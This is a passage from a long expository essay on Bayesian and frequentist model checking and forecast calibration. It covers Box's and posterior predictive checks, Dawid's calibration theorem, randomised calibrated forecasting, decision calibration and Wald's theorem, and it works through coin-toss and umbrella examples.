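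Suppose again that three of twelve tosses land heads, and that the model is certain the coin is fair. If the tosser planned twelve tosses, Box's check gives 0.146, twice the earlier p-value because it also counts results with too many heads. If the plan was to stop at the third head, it gives 0.033. Box accepted that the check would differ between the plans, and thought it should. But an owner who rejects models at the 5% level would keep this model under the first plan and reject it under the second, which brings back the original dispute.

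Box defended the check by saying that nobody should use it in this way. He meant it as a rough comparison of signal with noise, to show which oddities are worth following up, and he expected analysts to do much of their checking with graphs. This is reasonable for a scientist who will run another experiment next month, but less helpful to someone who must decide today whether the model is good enough.

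Leonard similarly objected that two models can give the observed data the same probability density and still get different results from Box's check, because they spread the rest of their probability differently. He thought that, without outside information, such models should count as equally good. He also doubted that a test could be convincing without a specified alternative, since a check that is good at catching one fault may be poor at catching another.

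### When the check depends too much on the prior

Suppose a measurement has a standard error of 1, the prior for the true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, and the result is 500. The result is five standard deviations from the model's predicted mean, and Box's check gives a probability of less than one in a million. If the prior's standard deviation were 1,000, the check would give 0.62. Yet the posterior mean is nearly the same under both priors, 499.95 with the first and 499.9995 with the second.

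Little calls this unappealing, because the check can reject a model over a choice that hardly affects its conclusions. Leonard (2021), in *5 enigmatic eighties*, recalls warning Box of the problem shortly before Box presented the 1980 paper, and says Box "nevertheless went proudly ahead".

The problem is worse for the conventional "noninformative" priors, many of which are improper: their total probability is infinite. As the normal prior widens, the predictive distribution spreads out, and in the limit there is no distribution left to compare the data with.

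In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) considered normally distributed data with an unknown mean and variance. They recommended checking the residuals, the differences between the observations and their average, before comparing the variance and the mean with the prior. The residual checks do not depend on the prior, so they work even when it is completely vague, but the formal checks of the mean and variance do not work with a vague prior.

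They tried this on a textbook example in which the prior mean was 2 and ten observations averaged 4.2. The mean and variance both passed. But the textbook gave only summaries of the data, so nobody could check the residuals. An analyst who keeps only the summaries discards the evidence about whether the model's basic form is right.

The coin works in a similar way. With a uniform prior for the chance of heads, every number of heads from 0 to 12 has the same predictive probability, 1/13. No count can therefore discredit the model, but the order of the tosses can. If the tosses are independent, all 220 arrangements of three heads and nine tails are equally probable, whatever the prior. Suppose the heads came on the last three tosses. Only two of the 220 arrangements keep all the heads together and all the tails together, so the probability of such a split is 0.009. If the plan was to stop at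 the third head, only one of the 55 possible arrangements is split this way, and the probability is 0.018. In both cases the owner has reason to suspect the thumb. Varying the prior would not have revealed this, because under each prior in the earlier sections the posterior is the same for any order of the tosses.

### Posterior predictive checks

Donald Rubin suggested in 1984 that analysts compare the data with what the fitted model predicts. The analyst draws a value of θ from the posterior, uses it to simulate a new dataset of the same size, and calculates some feature of it, such as the smallest value. The analyst repeats this thousands of times. The posterior predictive p-value is the proportion of simulated datasets in which the feature is at least as extreme as in the real one. This works with an improper prior as long as the posterior is proper, and the result usually depends much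 less on the prior than Box's check does.

*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) discusses a standard example, Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light from 1882. Two are far too low, and a check on the smallest value shows that a normal distribution doesn't fit. A check on asymmetry in the middle of the data gives a p-value of about 0.21, which a well-known textbook interpreted as ordinary sampling variation.

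Hjort and colleagues object that nobody can tell whether 0.21 is surprising without knowing what values a correct model would produce. Unlike ordinary p-values, posterior predictive p-values from a correct model tend to cluster around 1/2, because the analyst fits the model to the same data used to test it. For a normal mean with a very flat prior, a natural check of the distance between the data and the mean gives 1/2 whatever the data are.

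Given the result of 500, a new measurement has a 0.49 probability of being at least as high, so the result passes the check. Andrew Gelman and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland disagreed about such a case in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014). Greenland would suspect that someone had recorded the data wrongly or even made them up, and would refuse to combine them with the prior. Gelman considered the posterior fine for future inferences. Greenland also said that the method uses the data twice, once to form the posterior and again to decide what counts as extreme. Gelman replied that the p-value is simply a probability given the data, and so uses them once.

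The right check depends on what the model is for. Gelman observed that a model can predict new data well for existing groups but badly for new ones. A model of exam results in fifty schools, for example, may have plenty of data on each school but a poor estimate of how schools vary. Its posterior would be good enough for planning next year at those fifty, but not for predicting results at a school about to open. That prediction depends heavily on the prior for a new school, so a check that ignores the prior's failure is the wrong one. Greenland suggested always reporting a prior or recalibrated check alongside the posterior one. This seems right, because a conflict between the two gives the analyst reason to examine the prior and how the data were recorded.

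### Making the checks more reliable

A check whose p-values cluster around 1/2 will miss many faults, but it can also raise too many false alarms. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) constructs cases in which a true model gets a p-value of 0.05 or less more than 5% of the time.

Hjort and colleagues proposed simulating many datasets from the prior and the model, calculating the posterior predictive p-value for each, and seeing where the p-value from the real data falls among them. This restores the usual meaning of a p-value. It also restores the dependence on the prior, which they think is appropriate. For the result of 500, the calibrated value is again less than one in a million.

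Another approach, the partial posterior predictive check, removes the information in the tested feature from the data before updating. In simulations of grouped data, *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (2008) found that this gave nearly uniform p-values with as few as five groups, whereas p-values from the ordinary posterior check were still far from uniform with 200. But these partial checks can be hard to calculate. Other statisticians fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest, which gives valid p-values but wastes information.

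Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, test the model without splitting the data. If θ is drawn from the prior and the data are then generated from the model, a single random draw from the posterior has the same distribution as the prior. They rewrite every random part of the model, including the individual errors, as a number between 0 and 1. If the model is correct, one posterior draw of these numbers is a set of independent uniform values, so ordinary tests can check for extremes, uneven spread or dependence. Results from different draws are related because they share the same data, so Covington and Miller combine them with a formula that allows for this. In their simulations, the false alarm rate stayed close to the target for targets up to 5%.

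An analyst can also divide a total allowance of, say, 5% between successive checks while improving the model. A weakness is that a fault in one part of the model can make another part look wrong. If a model assumes normal errors but the real ones include huge outliers, the model's estimate of their spread will also look extreme. Because the method tests the prior along with everything else, it would raise an alarm at 500, as Box's did. The method makes the check more reliable but doesn't settle whether that alarm matters.

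### Calibrated Bayes

Little built on Box's and Rubin's work to develop a general position called calibrated Bayes. It holds that inference within a model should be Bayesian and that model assessment should draw on frequentist ideas. Rubin wanted practitioners to be Bayesians in principle but "calibrated to the real world in practice". Little also counts Philip Dawid among those who advanced the idea.

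Under Little's compromise, frequentists have to accept that an analyst who looks at the data before a clinical trial ends doesn't need to correct the posterior. But Little adds that repeated looks make the posterior more sensitive to the prior, so these trials need especially careful checks. Strict Bayesians have to accept tests that violate the likelihood principle. In *Calibrated Bayes Analysis of Cluster-Randomized Trials*, Liu, Warren and colleagues (2026) apply the compromise to trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment, and judge their Bayesian intervals by how often they would contain the true effect even if the model were wrong.

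Little admits that the position is sketchy about where model checking ends and inference begins. A more serious worry is that a bad model may pass the checks. He describes a survey simulation by Hansen, Madow and Tepping in which the sampling rate differed between groups of the population. A simple model that ignored the groups could pass the usual diagnostic checks and still give a seriously biased estimate. With a large sample, even a slight fault in the model can matter more than random error. Little recommends including the groups from the start unless there is a convincing reason to leave them out. How much a passed check should count in a model's favor therefore depends on how likely the check was to catch a fault that would change the decision.

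### Models as conjectures to refute

Gelman and Shalizi depart further than Little from the usual philosophy of Bayesian statistics, in which learning consists of raising and lowering the probabilities of hypotheses. They say that this makes little sense in the social sciences, where everyone knows that all the models are false. They see a Bayesian model, including its prior, as a conjecture whose consequences the analyst deduces and then tries to refute. The prior is an assumption that stabilises the estimates. It can be tested like the rest of the model, and it need not describe anyone's beliefs. They consider these tests close in spirit to Deborah Mayo's, although she is a frequentist.

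Their best example is the redrawing of electoral districts in American states. Gelman and Gary King began with a standard model in which redrawing shifts the balance between the parties by a constant amount. A graph showed that the model did not fit, because past bias towards one party predicted later bias much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. In the revised model, the main effect of redrawing was instead to reduce bias towards either party. They could refute the first model without a rival to compare it with, and the way it failed to fit suggested the second.

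This is a convincing account of how good applied work often proceeds, but it gives the analyst a lot of freedom. The analyst chooses which graphs to draw, and Box warned that people can find a pattern in almost any data. He wanted significance tests partly to guard against this. An analyst who revises a model until it fits and then calculates a posterior from the same data will also tend to be overconfident.

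### Acting without a model

A failed check leaves the analyst with no trustworthy posterior and no replacement. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to physics at the start of the twentieth century. Mercury's orbit and the photoelectric effect, among other anomalies, had shown that Newtonian physics could not be entirely right, but relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. Engineers could still sensibly use Newton's laws to build bridges, where the errors were far too small to matter.

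With enough data, a check will reject any model, so refusing to use rejected models would mean using none. The first step is therefore to find out whether the fault affects the decision. In Box's example with eight successes, a manager who only needs to know whether the chance of success exceeds 0.1 can proceed, because the prior and the data both suggest that it does. But they disagree about whether it exceeds 0.5. The prior alone gives this a probability of 0.2%, while the data with a uniform prior give 97%. The posterior gives 13%, a compromise between two sources that the check has shown to conflict, so a manager whose decision depends on the 0.5 threshold cannot proceed.

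Box would advise the second manager to learn more. He recommended spending no more than a quarter of the budget on the first experiment, because its surprises should shape the next one. Bailey and Box likewise say that an investigator whose model fails should either modify it or collect more data on the part that failed.

But the manager may have to act first, and Box's theory gives no rule for doing so. The check doesn't assign probabilities to the alternatives or take losses into account. One reasonable course is to consider separately what the prior and the data each suggest, then choose the act with the smallest worst shortfall across the two, or one that is easy to undo. This is only a stopgap, since both may be wrong, but it is better than acting on the 13% as if the model had passed the check.

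The coin's owner is in a better position. If the heads came on the last three tosses, the owner can put the coin away and later ask someone else to toss it. Replacing the coin won't help if the problem is how the first person tossed it.

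## Dawid's theorem: calibration as a check on a coherent forecaster

Box's check starts from an explicit model. A weather forecaster who announces a chance of rain every evening may not have one, but builds up a long record of forecasts and outcomes that anyone can examine. The forecasts are calibrated if the stated chances match the observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days given a 30% chance. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster is always certain of meeting this standard, even though it looks frequentist because it concerns how often events happen. He thought this certainty was a serious problem for Bayesian theory.

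### What the theorem says

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster who has coherent probabilities for every possible future course of the weather. Each evening the forecaster announces the probability of rain the next day, given everything known so far, including whether it rained on each earlier day.

A critic then chooses a test set of days, using any rule that decides whether to include a day before anyone knows that day's weather. The set might contain every Monday, every day after a wet day, or every day with a forecast between 29% and 31%. If the critic could see the weather first, they could pick only dry days and discredit anyone who gave those days any chance of rain.

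Dawid proved that if the test set never ends, the forecaster gives probability 1 to the gap between the average forecast on the test days and the proportion of those days on which it rains shrinking to zero. He assumed nothing about the real weather or where the forecaster's probabilities came from, and one day's weather may depend on another's in any way. But this probability is the forecaster's own, so the theorem does not guarantee that the forecasts will actually be calibrated.

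The proof tracks the forecaster's error on each day, which is the outcome (1 for wet, 0 for dry) minus the forecast. The forecaster expects each error to be zero on average, because the forecast is the forecaster's own expectation of the outcome. The critic's choice of days doesn't change this, because the critic uses only what the forecaster knows.

Suppose we divide the error on the nth test day by n and keep a running total. The forecaster expects each addition to be zero on average, so in the forecaster's view the total is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is its present value. An outcome of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the nth addition raises the variance of the total by at most 1/(4n²), and the variance never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite limit with probability 1. Kronecker's lemma then implies that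 the average error, which is the gap between the frequency of rain and the average forecast, shrinks to zero.

This certainty is misplaced for the owner who considered only 50% and 25% as possible chances of heads when the true chance was 40%. That owner's forecasts approach 50% and settle about ten percentage points too high, an outcome to which the owner gave zero probability before the first toss.

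### An incoherent repair

Suppose a forecaster announced a 30% chance of rain on each of 500 days, and it rained on only 100 of them, or 20%. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of so few wet days was less than one in a million. Other people who use the forecasts can read every 30% as 20% from now on, but the forecaster cannot do this and stay coherent. The forecaster has already used everything known tonight, including this poor record, to arrive at 30% for tomorrow. Replacing it with 20% would give the same event two probabilities on the same information.

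The repair would be coherent if the forecaster had made all the forecasts in advance, because the early results would then be new information about the later days. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) finds that the guarantee also weakens in this case, because without feedback a forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent.

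Dawid found it paradoxical that coherence requires forecasters to be completely sure of their own calibration, when real forecasters are often miscalibrated and no sensible person is that sure. This requirement also conflicts with what Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that might happen. Dawid allowed an exception for events that nobody needs to worry about, such as a dart landing on one exact point, but miscalibration is not one of them. He wrote that this shook his confidence in the "universal applicability of the theory of coherence".

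Dawid answered that forecasters should treat their own probabilities like the output of a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and modify or discard once its predictions clearly fail. This is close to Box's view, which Dawid cited. He could find no clear logical principles for applying it, but thought its general message "unavoidable". He admitted that nothing guarantees that the incoherent forecasts will do better than the coherent ones. If it rains on 30% of the next 500 days, the adjustment will have made the forecasts worse.

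In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but disagreed about what it meant. Coherence only requires beliefs to fit together. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent, but will soon be proved wrong. Kadane also asked what finite record should convince a forecaster of miscalibration, since no finite record determines a long-run limit and the forecaster has already decided how to respond to every possible record.

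Kadane added that nobody could state such a distribution, which would have to anticipate every future meteorological discovery and its date of publication. This seems to help Dawid. If the forecaster never worked out the full distribution, the 30% was only an approximation, and 500 days of poor results are evidence that it was a bad one. Correcting it is then no more troubling than correcting a mistake in arithmetic. The paradox fully applies only to an ideal reasoner who has a probability for everything.

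### Rain whenever the forecast is low

Dawid doubted that any coherent distribution could correct itself as it went along and so be calibrated whatever weather occurred, but he did not rule it out. Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that none can. He let the real chance of rain depend on the forecast so that the two are never equal. For example, a forecast of 30% leads to an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 70% leads to a 30% chance.

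Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) gives a simpler version of the proof. An adversary controls the weather and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. The days with a forecast below 1/2 form one test set, and the remaining days form another. Every forecast in the first set is too low by more than 1/2, because it rains on all of those days, and every forecast in the second is too high by at least 1/2, because it never rains. At least one of the sets is infinite, and on that set the average forecast always differs from the frequency of rain by at least 1/2. The argument applies to any method that turns the past record into a definite forecast, whether or not the forecaster is coherent.

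The adversary doesn't have to exist either. The past record determines each forecast, so the adversary's weather is just one possible sequence, and it can be ordinary. A Bayesian might treat the days as independent and start with a uniform prior for the chance of rain. After r wet days out of n, this forecaster announces (r + 1)/(n + 2). The first forecast is 1/2, so the adversary keeps the first day dry. The next is 1/3, so the second day is wet. Then come 2/4 and a dry day, 2/5 and a wet day, 3/6 and a dry day. Alternating dry and wet days are therefore enough to defeat this forecaster. It never rains when the forecast is exactly 50%, and it always rains when the forecast is slightly lower.

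Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting method fails to be calibrated on uncountably many sequences. Dawid replied that the sequences on which every computable method fails are still sparse, because any computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. Belot measured how common failure is without using probabilities. His measure can be described as a game in which two players take turns extending a weather record by as many days as they like, and the second player wants to ruin the forecaster's calibration. At every turn, whatever the first player has done, the second can copy the adversary until the average error on one of the two test sets is at least about 1/4 in size, so the errors never settle at zero. Topologists call a set of sequences negligible if the second player can always keep the record out of it, and in this sense the set of sequences on which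 the forecaster is calibrated is negligible.

This is a strange guide to real weather, since by the same standard a typical infinite sequence of coin tosses has no stable frequency of heads. Belot saw no special problem for pragmatic Bayesian statisticians, because calibration in the infinite long run has little to do with practical questions. He was criticizing the view that rationality requires Bayesian beliefs. On that view, a rational person must be certain of succeeding at a task even though success is atypical by one respectable standard.

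### Forecasters who randomise

A forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be almost sure of long-run calibration whatever the weather, as Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). This holds even if the adversary knows the forecaster's method and all the past forecasts, as long as the adversary has to choose each day's weather without seeing that day's random draw. Hart reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that many editors rejected the paper without review because they thought the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

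Hart's own proof, from 1995, treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a rainmaker. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%, say. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every rainmaker strategy. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, in a finite game where the players can randomise, the forecaster must also have a single strategy that does just as well against every rainmaker strategy. Hart showed that N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N. That is 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points and a million days, or about 2,700 years, for an error of one point.

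Randomising isn't necessary if the critic agrees to pool nearby forecasts. In the alternating weather, the uniform-prior forecaster fails only because the test separates forecasts of exactly 50% from forecasts of slightly less. Smooth calibration is a weaker standard that lets errors at nearly equal forecasts cancel. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Ji and Gu (2026) cite a method without randomisation whose forecasts over T days always differ from some perfectly calibrated sequence by at most 2√T + 1 in total. For 10,000 days this is 201, an average of about two percentage points a day. Ji and Gu proved that no method can guarantee a total that grows more slowly than √T.

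So people who know no meteorology can be calibrated, and Foster and Hart (2023) note that this casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise. The same problem affects any test that ends after a finite number of days and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a theorem of Sandroni's showing that someone who knows such a test but nothing about the weather can pass it just as reliably by randomising their forecasts. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat it as a random choice among known tests.

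Passing a calibration test is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, at least in someone who is trying to pass, but failing one is more informative. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's findings on ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave a probability of 65% to good outcomes that happened only 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Anyone who planned around either group's figures would have done better to correct them first.

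### Judging forecasts without asking where they came from

Dawid developed the comparison of forecasts with outcomes into a general approach to statistics, which he called prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". The analyst uses a method of inference to make a series of forecasts, each one step ahead, and checks how well they match the outcomes. In *Prequential probability* (1999), Dawid and Vovk state the approach's basic rule, the weak prequential principle. An assessment may depend only on the forecasts that the forecaster actually issued and on what happened, not on what the forecaster would have announced if the weather had been different.

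Ordinary p-values usually break this rule, because they depend on results that did not occur. One alternative Dawid and Vovk describe is a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1, bets at the forecaster's own odds and may never risk debt. If the gambler becomes very rich, something is wrong with the forecasts. Suppose the forecaster gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss of the coin, and the gambler bets as if the probability were 1/4. The gambler's money halves with each head and grows by half with each tail. After three heads in twelve tosses, the gambler has about £4.80. This is the likelihood ratio from the original example, and the stopping rule doesn't affect it.

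The origin of the forecasts doesn't matter, so people from rival schools can compete on equal terms. A frequentist can forecast with the observed frequency, a Bayesian can use a posterior, and somebody with no theory at all can guess. *Prequential Analysis* explains that no observation contributes to its own forecast, so the contest also avoids a weakness of posterior predictive checks. But the contest needs outcomes, which may never arrive for some of the AI commitments discussed later.

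Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, used a stricter standard that requires calibration on a large collection of test sets. He proved that any two series of forecasts that meet this standard must agree in the long run, and suggested treating the agreed values as objective probabilities, relative to the information the forecasters used. This would settle a disagreement about the chance of rain without settling what probability means. But the agreement may come very late, and Belot's result implies that there are many possible sequences on which no computable method meets the standard.

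### What a miscalibrated forecast costs

A commuter decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it counts as a loss of 25 for the inconvenience, and getting soaked counts as a loss of 100. A commuter who trusts the forecasts takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%, and so loses 25 on every day with a forecast of 30%. If it rains on only 20% of those days, leaving the umbrella at home would lose an average of 20 a day, so acting on the forecast loses 5 a day more than ignoring it.

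The loss depends on the decision as well as on the error. For a second commuter, carrying a heavier umbrella means a loss of 40. This commuter would leave it at home whether the chance of rain was 20% or 30%, so the same miscalibration causes no loss.

The first commuter's 5 a day is an example of swap regret, which is how much a person could have reduced their losses by consistently replacing one act with another, here "carry" with "leave at home". *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known result that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who acts on them alone has any swap regret, whatever acts and losses they face.

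Calibration also lets people predict the total loss from a policy over a finite number of days. If the forecast is 20% on 200 days and it rains on 20% of them, a commuter who leaves the umbrella at home on all 200 gets soaked 40 times, a total loss of 4,000 that the forecasts alone were enough to predict. Höltgen (2024) uses this property in *Practical foundations for probability* to explain when maximising expected utility makes sense. The argument doesn't need an infinite sequence of days, so it avoids Kadane's question about what a finite record can show.

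### Calibrated but useless

Suppose again that dry and wet days alternate. The table shows what three forecasters would cost the first commuter.

| Forecasts on dry and wet days | Calibrated? | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | yes | 25.00 |
| 0% and 100% | yes | 12.50 |
| 10% and 90% | no | 12.50 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless, because the commuter carries the umbrella every day, just as they would if they knew only that half of all days are wet. The third forecaster is miscalibrated but leaves the commuter no worse off than the perfect one does. Calibration measures whether the numbers are right on average, and a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell wet days from dry ones.

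A critic could show the flaw in the constant forecast by testing odd and even days separately, but would have to think of that test first. Dawid and Vovk compare forecasts more directly by adding up the losses from the decisions that each set implies. The constant forecaster then loses 12.50 more a day, even if nobody has noticed the pattern in the weather.

### Which kinds of calibration protect a decision

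No single commuter needs perfect calibration. Decision calibration requires only that the forecasts be right on average within each group of days on which a given person chooses the same act. The first commuter has two such groups, the days with the umbrella and the days without it. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) includes a proof that this is enough to eliminate swap regret for the people whose choices define the groups.

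The protection is limited, however, because errors in different forecasts can cancel. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 50% of an equal number of days with a forecast of 40%. The average forecast and the overall frequency of rain are both 35%, and the commuter does better carrying the umbrella every day than leaving it at home every day. But leaving it at home only on the 30% days would save an average of 5 on each of those days.

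Smooth calibration, which a forecaster can achieve without randomising, protects decisions less well. Take the uniform-prior forecaster in alternating weather and a commuter who loses 50 by carrying an umbrella, and so carries it when the forecast is at least 50%. On dry days the forecast is exactly 50%, and the commuter carries the umbrella unnecessarily. On wet days the forecast is slightly lower, and the commuter gets soaked. The average loss is 75 a day, compared with 50 for carrying the umbrella every day. Yet the forecasts are almost perfect by the smooth standard, since moving them all to exactly 50% would make them calibrated.

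The commuter can avoid this trap by rounding each forecast to the nearest 10% before acting. Every forecast from the tenth day onwards then becomes 50%, and the loss falls to 50 a day. Bairaktari and colleagues show that rounding also solves a problem with measuring calibration from a limited record. If a forecaster never gives the same number twice, each forecast has only one outcome, and in hindsight a different act would always have been better on either the wet days or the dry days. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can then seem to cause large losses, however long the record. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both limit the loss from acting on unrounded forecasts and reliably approach zero when calculated from a calibrated forecaster's record.

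Their own measure is for people who round forecasts. It limits those people's swap regret in every decision problem with bounded payoffs. Its sampling error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts, while the error of the best earlier measures with the same guarantee shrinks only with the cube root.

All these guarantees apply only to people who know nothing beyond the forecast, as Jessica Hullman (2024) stresses in *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions*. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days when the forecast is 20%. The sky is black at breakfast on a fifth of these days, and it rains on 60% of the black-sky days and 10% of the others. A commuter who takes the umbrella when the sky is black saves 35 on each of those mornings. Similarly, hospitals often keep a doctor in charge of a decision because the doctor may notice something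 about the patient that the model doesn't have. Calibration doesn't tell the doctor how to combine that observation with the model's 20%.

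## Procedures that satisfy Bayesians and frequentists at once

Frequentists and Bayesians can both value a calibrated forecast, whoever made it. Statisticians have also looked for estimates, intervals and tests designed to meet both schools' standards. Such a procedure could let the coin's owner follow both a frequentist adviser and a Bayesian one. Several exist, but all have drawbacks, and the advisers may still disagree about what to do with the result.

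### Wald's theorem

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, judged a procedure by its risk, which is its loss in each possible state of the world, averaged over the data that might occur in that state. Calculating risk separately for each state requires no prior. One procedure dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state.

Suppose the coin either is fair or lands heads a quarter of the time, with the same losses as before. The table gives the risks of four rules and the prior probabilities of fairness for which a Bayesian would choose each.

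| Replace the coin after | Risk if fair | Risk if biased | Best for priors of |
|---|---|---|---|
| one head or fewer in the first six tosses | 0.44 | 0.47 | – |
| two heads or fewer in twelve | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.78 |
| three heads or fewer in twelve | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.29 to 0.55 |
| four heads or fewer in twelve | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.29 |

Replacing the coin at three heads or fewer in twelve tosses has a lower risk in both states than stopping after six tosses, so nobody should stop looking after six. Among the remaining rules, a lower risk in one state comes with a higher risk in the other, and each rule is the best choice under some prior.

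Wald proved that when there are finitely many states, every undominated procedure is Bayesian for some prior (Duanmu and Roy 2016, *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*). Conversely, every Bayesian procedure is undominated if its prior gives each state positive probability.

A graph shows why. Each rule is a point, with its risk for a fair coin on one axis and its risk for a biased coin on the other. Choosing between two rules at random gives the points on the line between them, so the available rules fill a convex shape. An undominated rule lies on the lower left edge, where a line can touch the shape without cutting through it. All points on that line have the same average risk under one prior, and the line's slope gives the prior odds.

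The link between undominated and Bayesian procedures is weaker when there are infinitely many states. Under further conditions, an undominated procedure is still a limit of Bayesian ones, but such a limit can itself be dominated. Charles Stein showed this for estimating three or more unrelated normal means at once. The ordinary averages are a limit of Bayesian estimates, yet shrinking them towards a fixed point gives a lower expected total squared error whatever the true means are.

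Wald's theorem gives frequentists a reason to use Bayesian procedures without believing in priors. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) considers forecasting a coin's next toss, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual result. If the true chance of heads is 0.3, using the proportion of heads so far as the forecast after five tosses has infinite expected loss. There is a 17% chance that all five tosses land the same way, and the forecast then gives zero probability to the other side, which may come up next. Adding half a head and half a tail to the record before taking the proportion, as a Bayesian with Jeffreys's prior would, gives a lower expected loss for every chance of heads between 0 and 1.

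But being undominated is a weak recommendation. Someone who always forecasts 0.3 is undominated, since nobody can do better if the chance of heads is 0.3. If the chance is 0.7, this forecaster's long-run average loss is 0.95, when 0.61 is achievable.

### A prior that nobody has to believe

A cautious frequentist may want the minimax procedure, which has the smallest worst-case risk. Suppose the owner has planned twelve tosses and wants to estimate the chance of heads, with squared error as the loss. After x heads in n tosses, the minimax estimate is (x + √n/2)/(n + √n). For three heads in twelve tosses this is 0.306, which is also the posterior mean under a Beta(1.73, 1.73) prior. That prior has the same weight as 1.73 earlier heads and 1.73 earlier tails.

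The posterior mean has a risk of 0.0125 whatever the coin's chance of heads. It is minimax because any method with a smaller worst-case risk would also have a smaller average risk under the Beta prior, and the posterior mean already has the smallest. Estimating with the plain proportion, which gives 0.25 here, has a risk of 0.0208 if the coin is fair. Its risk is lower than the posterior mean's only when the true chance of heads is below about 0.18 or above about 0.82.

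*Controlling the degree of caution in statistical inference* (Bickel, 2018) quotes Bradley Efron's definition of frequentists as Bayesians who want good, or at least tolerable, results whichever prior is correct. The Beta prior serves that aim and need not be anyone's opinion about coins. It would be an odd opinion, because it depends on how many tosses the owner plans. For 1,200 tosses it becomes Beta(17.3, 17.3), which puts much more probability on the coin being nearly fair.

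Frequentists may not want the minimax estimate either. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* lists approximate unbiasedness among the usual frequentist requirements, but when the true chance of heads is 0.25, the minimax estimate is too high on average, at 0.306.

Wald's theorem also does not settle the stopping-rule dispute. If the plan is to toss the coin twelve times, the 5% rule is to replace it at two heads or fewer, which matches what a Bayesian with a prior between 0.55 and 0.78 would do. If the plan is to stop at the third head, the 5% rule is to replace the coin when that head takes twelve tosses or more, which matches a prior between 0.44 and 0.55. An owner who follows the 5% rule under both plans therefore acts like a Bayesian whose prior changes with the plan. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to each plan separately.

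### Intervals that both schools can report

A frequentist's 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time, while a Bayesian's 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% posterior probability. A matching prior makes the two intervals coincide, at least approximately. For a normal measurement with a known standard error, a flat prior makes them coincide exactly, and both schools report the measurement plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

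The probability a Bayesian assigns to an interval rarely matches its frequentist coverage exactly. In 1963 B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed that, in smooth problems with one unknown quantity, the coverage error of one-sided intervals from Jeffreys's prior shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size. For most other priors, it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Coverage is less regular for coin tosses because the number of heads must be a whole number. With twelve planned tosses, 95% intervals from Jeffreys's prior capture the true chance of heads 96.1% of the time if it is 1/2 and 95.4% of the time if it is 1/4, but only 90.5% of the time if it is 0.19.

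A Bayesian who wants matching intervals can no longer choose a prior to express an opinion. The matching prior also depends on the stopping rule, because coverage does. When a model has several unknown quantities, a prior that matches for one may not match for another.

### Adjusting the posterior afterwards

An analyst can instead keep a convenient prior and correct the resulting intervals. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, recommend this for psychologists, who often use default priors that express nobody's beliefs. If a method's intervals miss the true value at most 5% of the time whatever that value is, they also miss it at most 5% of the time on average under any prior. But a method that does well on average under one prior can still do badly at particular values.

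To correct a credible region, the analyst searches its boundary for the parameter values that give the highest p-value, then uses that p-value in place of the region's nominal error rate. A region labelled 95% might have a corrected level of only 85%, in which case the analyst needs a wider region to reach 95%.

Liu and colleagues first tried this on simulated regressions with 100 observations, in which the predictors affected both the average outcome and its spread. Ordinary Bayesian inference performed well when the prior matched the distribution that generated the true coefficients. When the prior did not match, ordinary inference too often rated the true values as implausible, especially with ten coefficients for the average and ten for the spread. The corrected version stayed within its nominal error rates in almost every condition. In a second simulation, of factor analysis, ordinary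 Bayesian inference was mostly valid but sometimes too cautious, and the correction removed the excess caution.

The correction can change a conclusion. In data on 82 patients hospitalized for depression, ordinary Bayesian inference gave strong evidence that the spread of depression scores changes with belief in fate. After the correction, the evidence was only moderate, and a simple regression with constant spread was largely sufficient.

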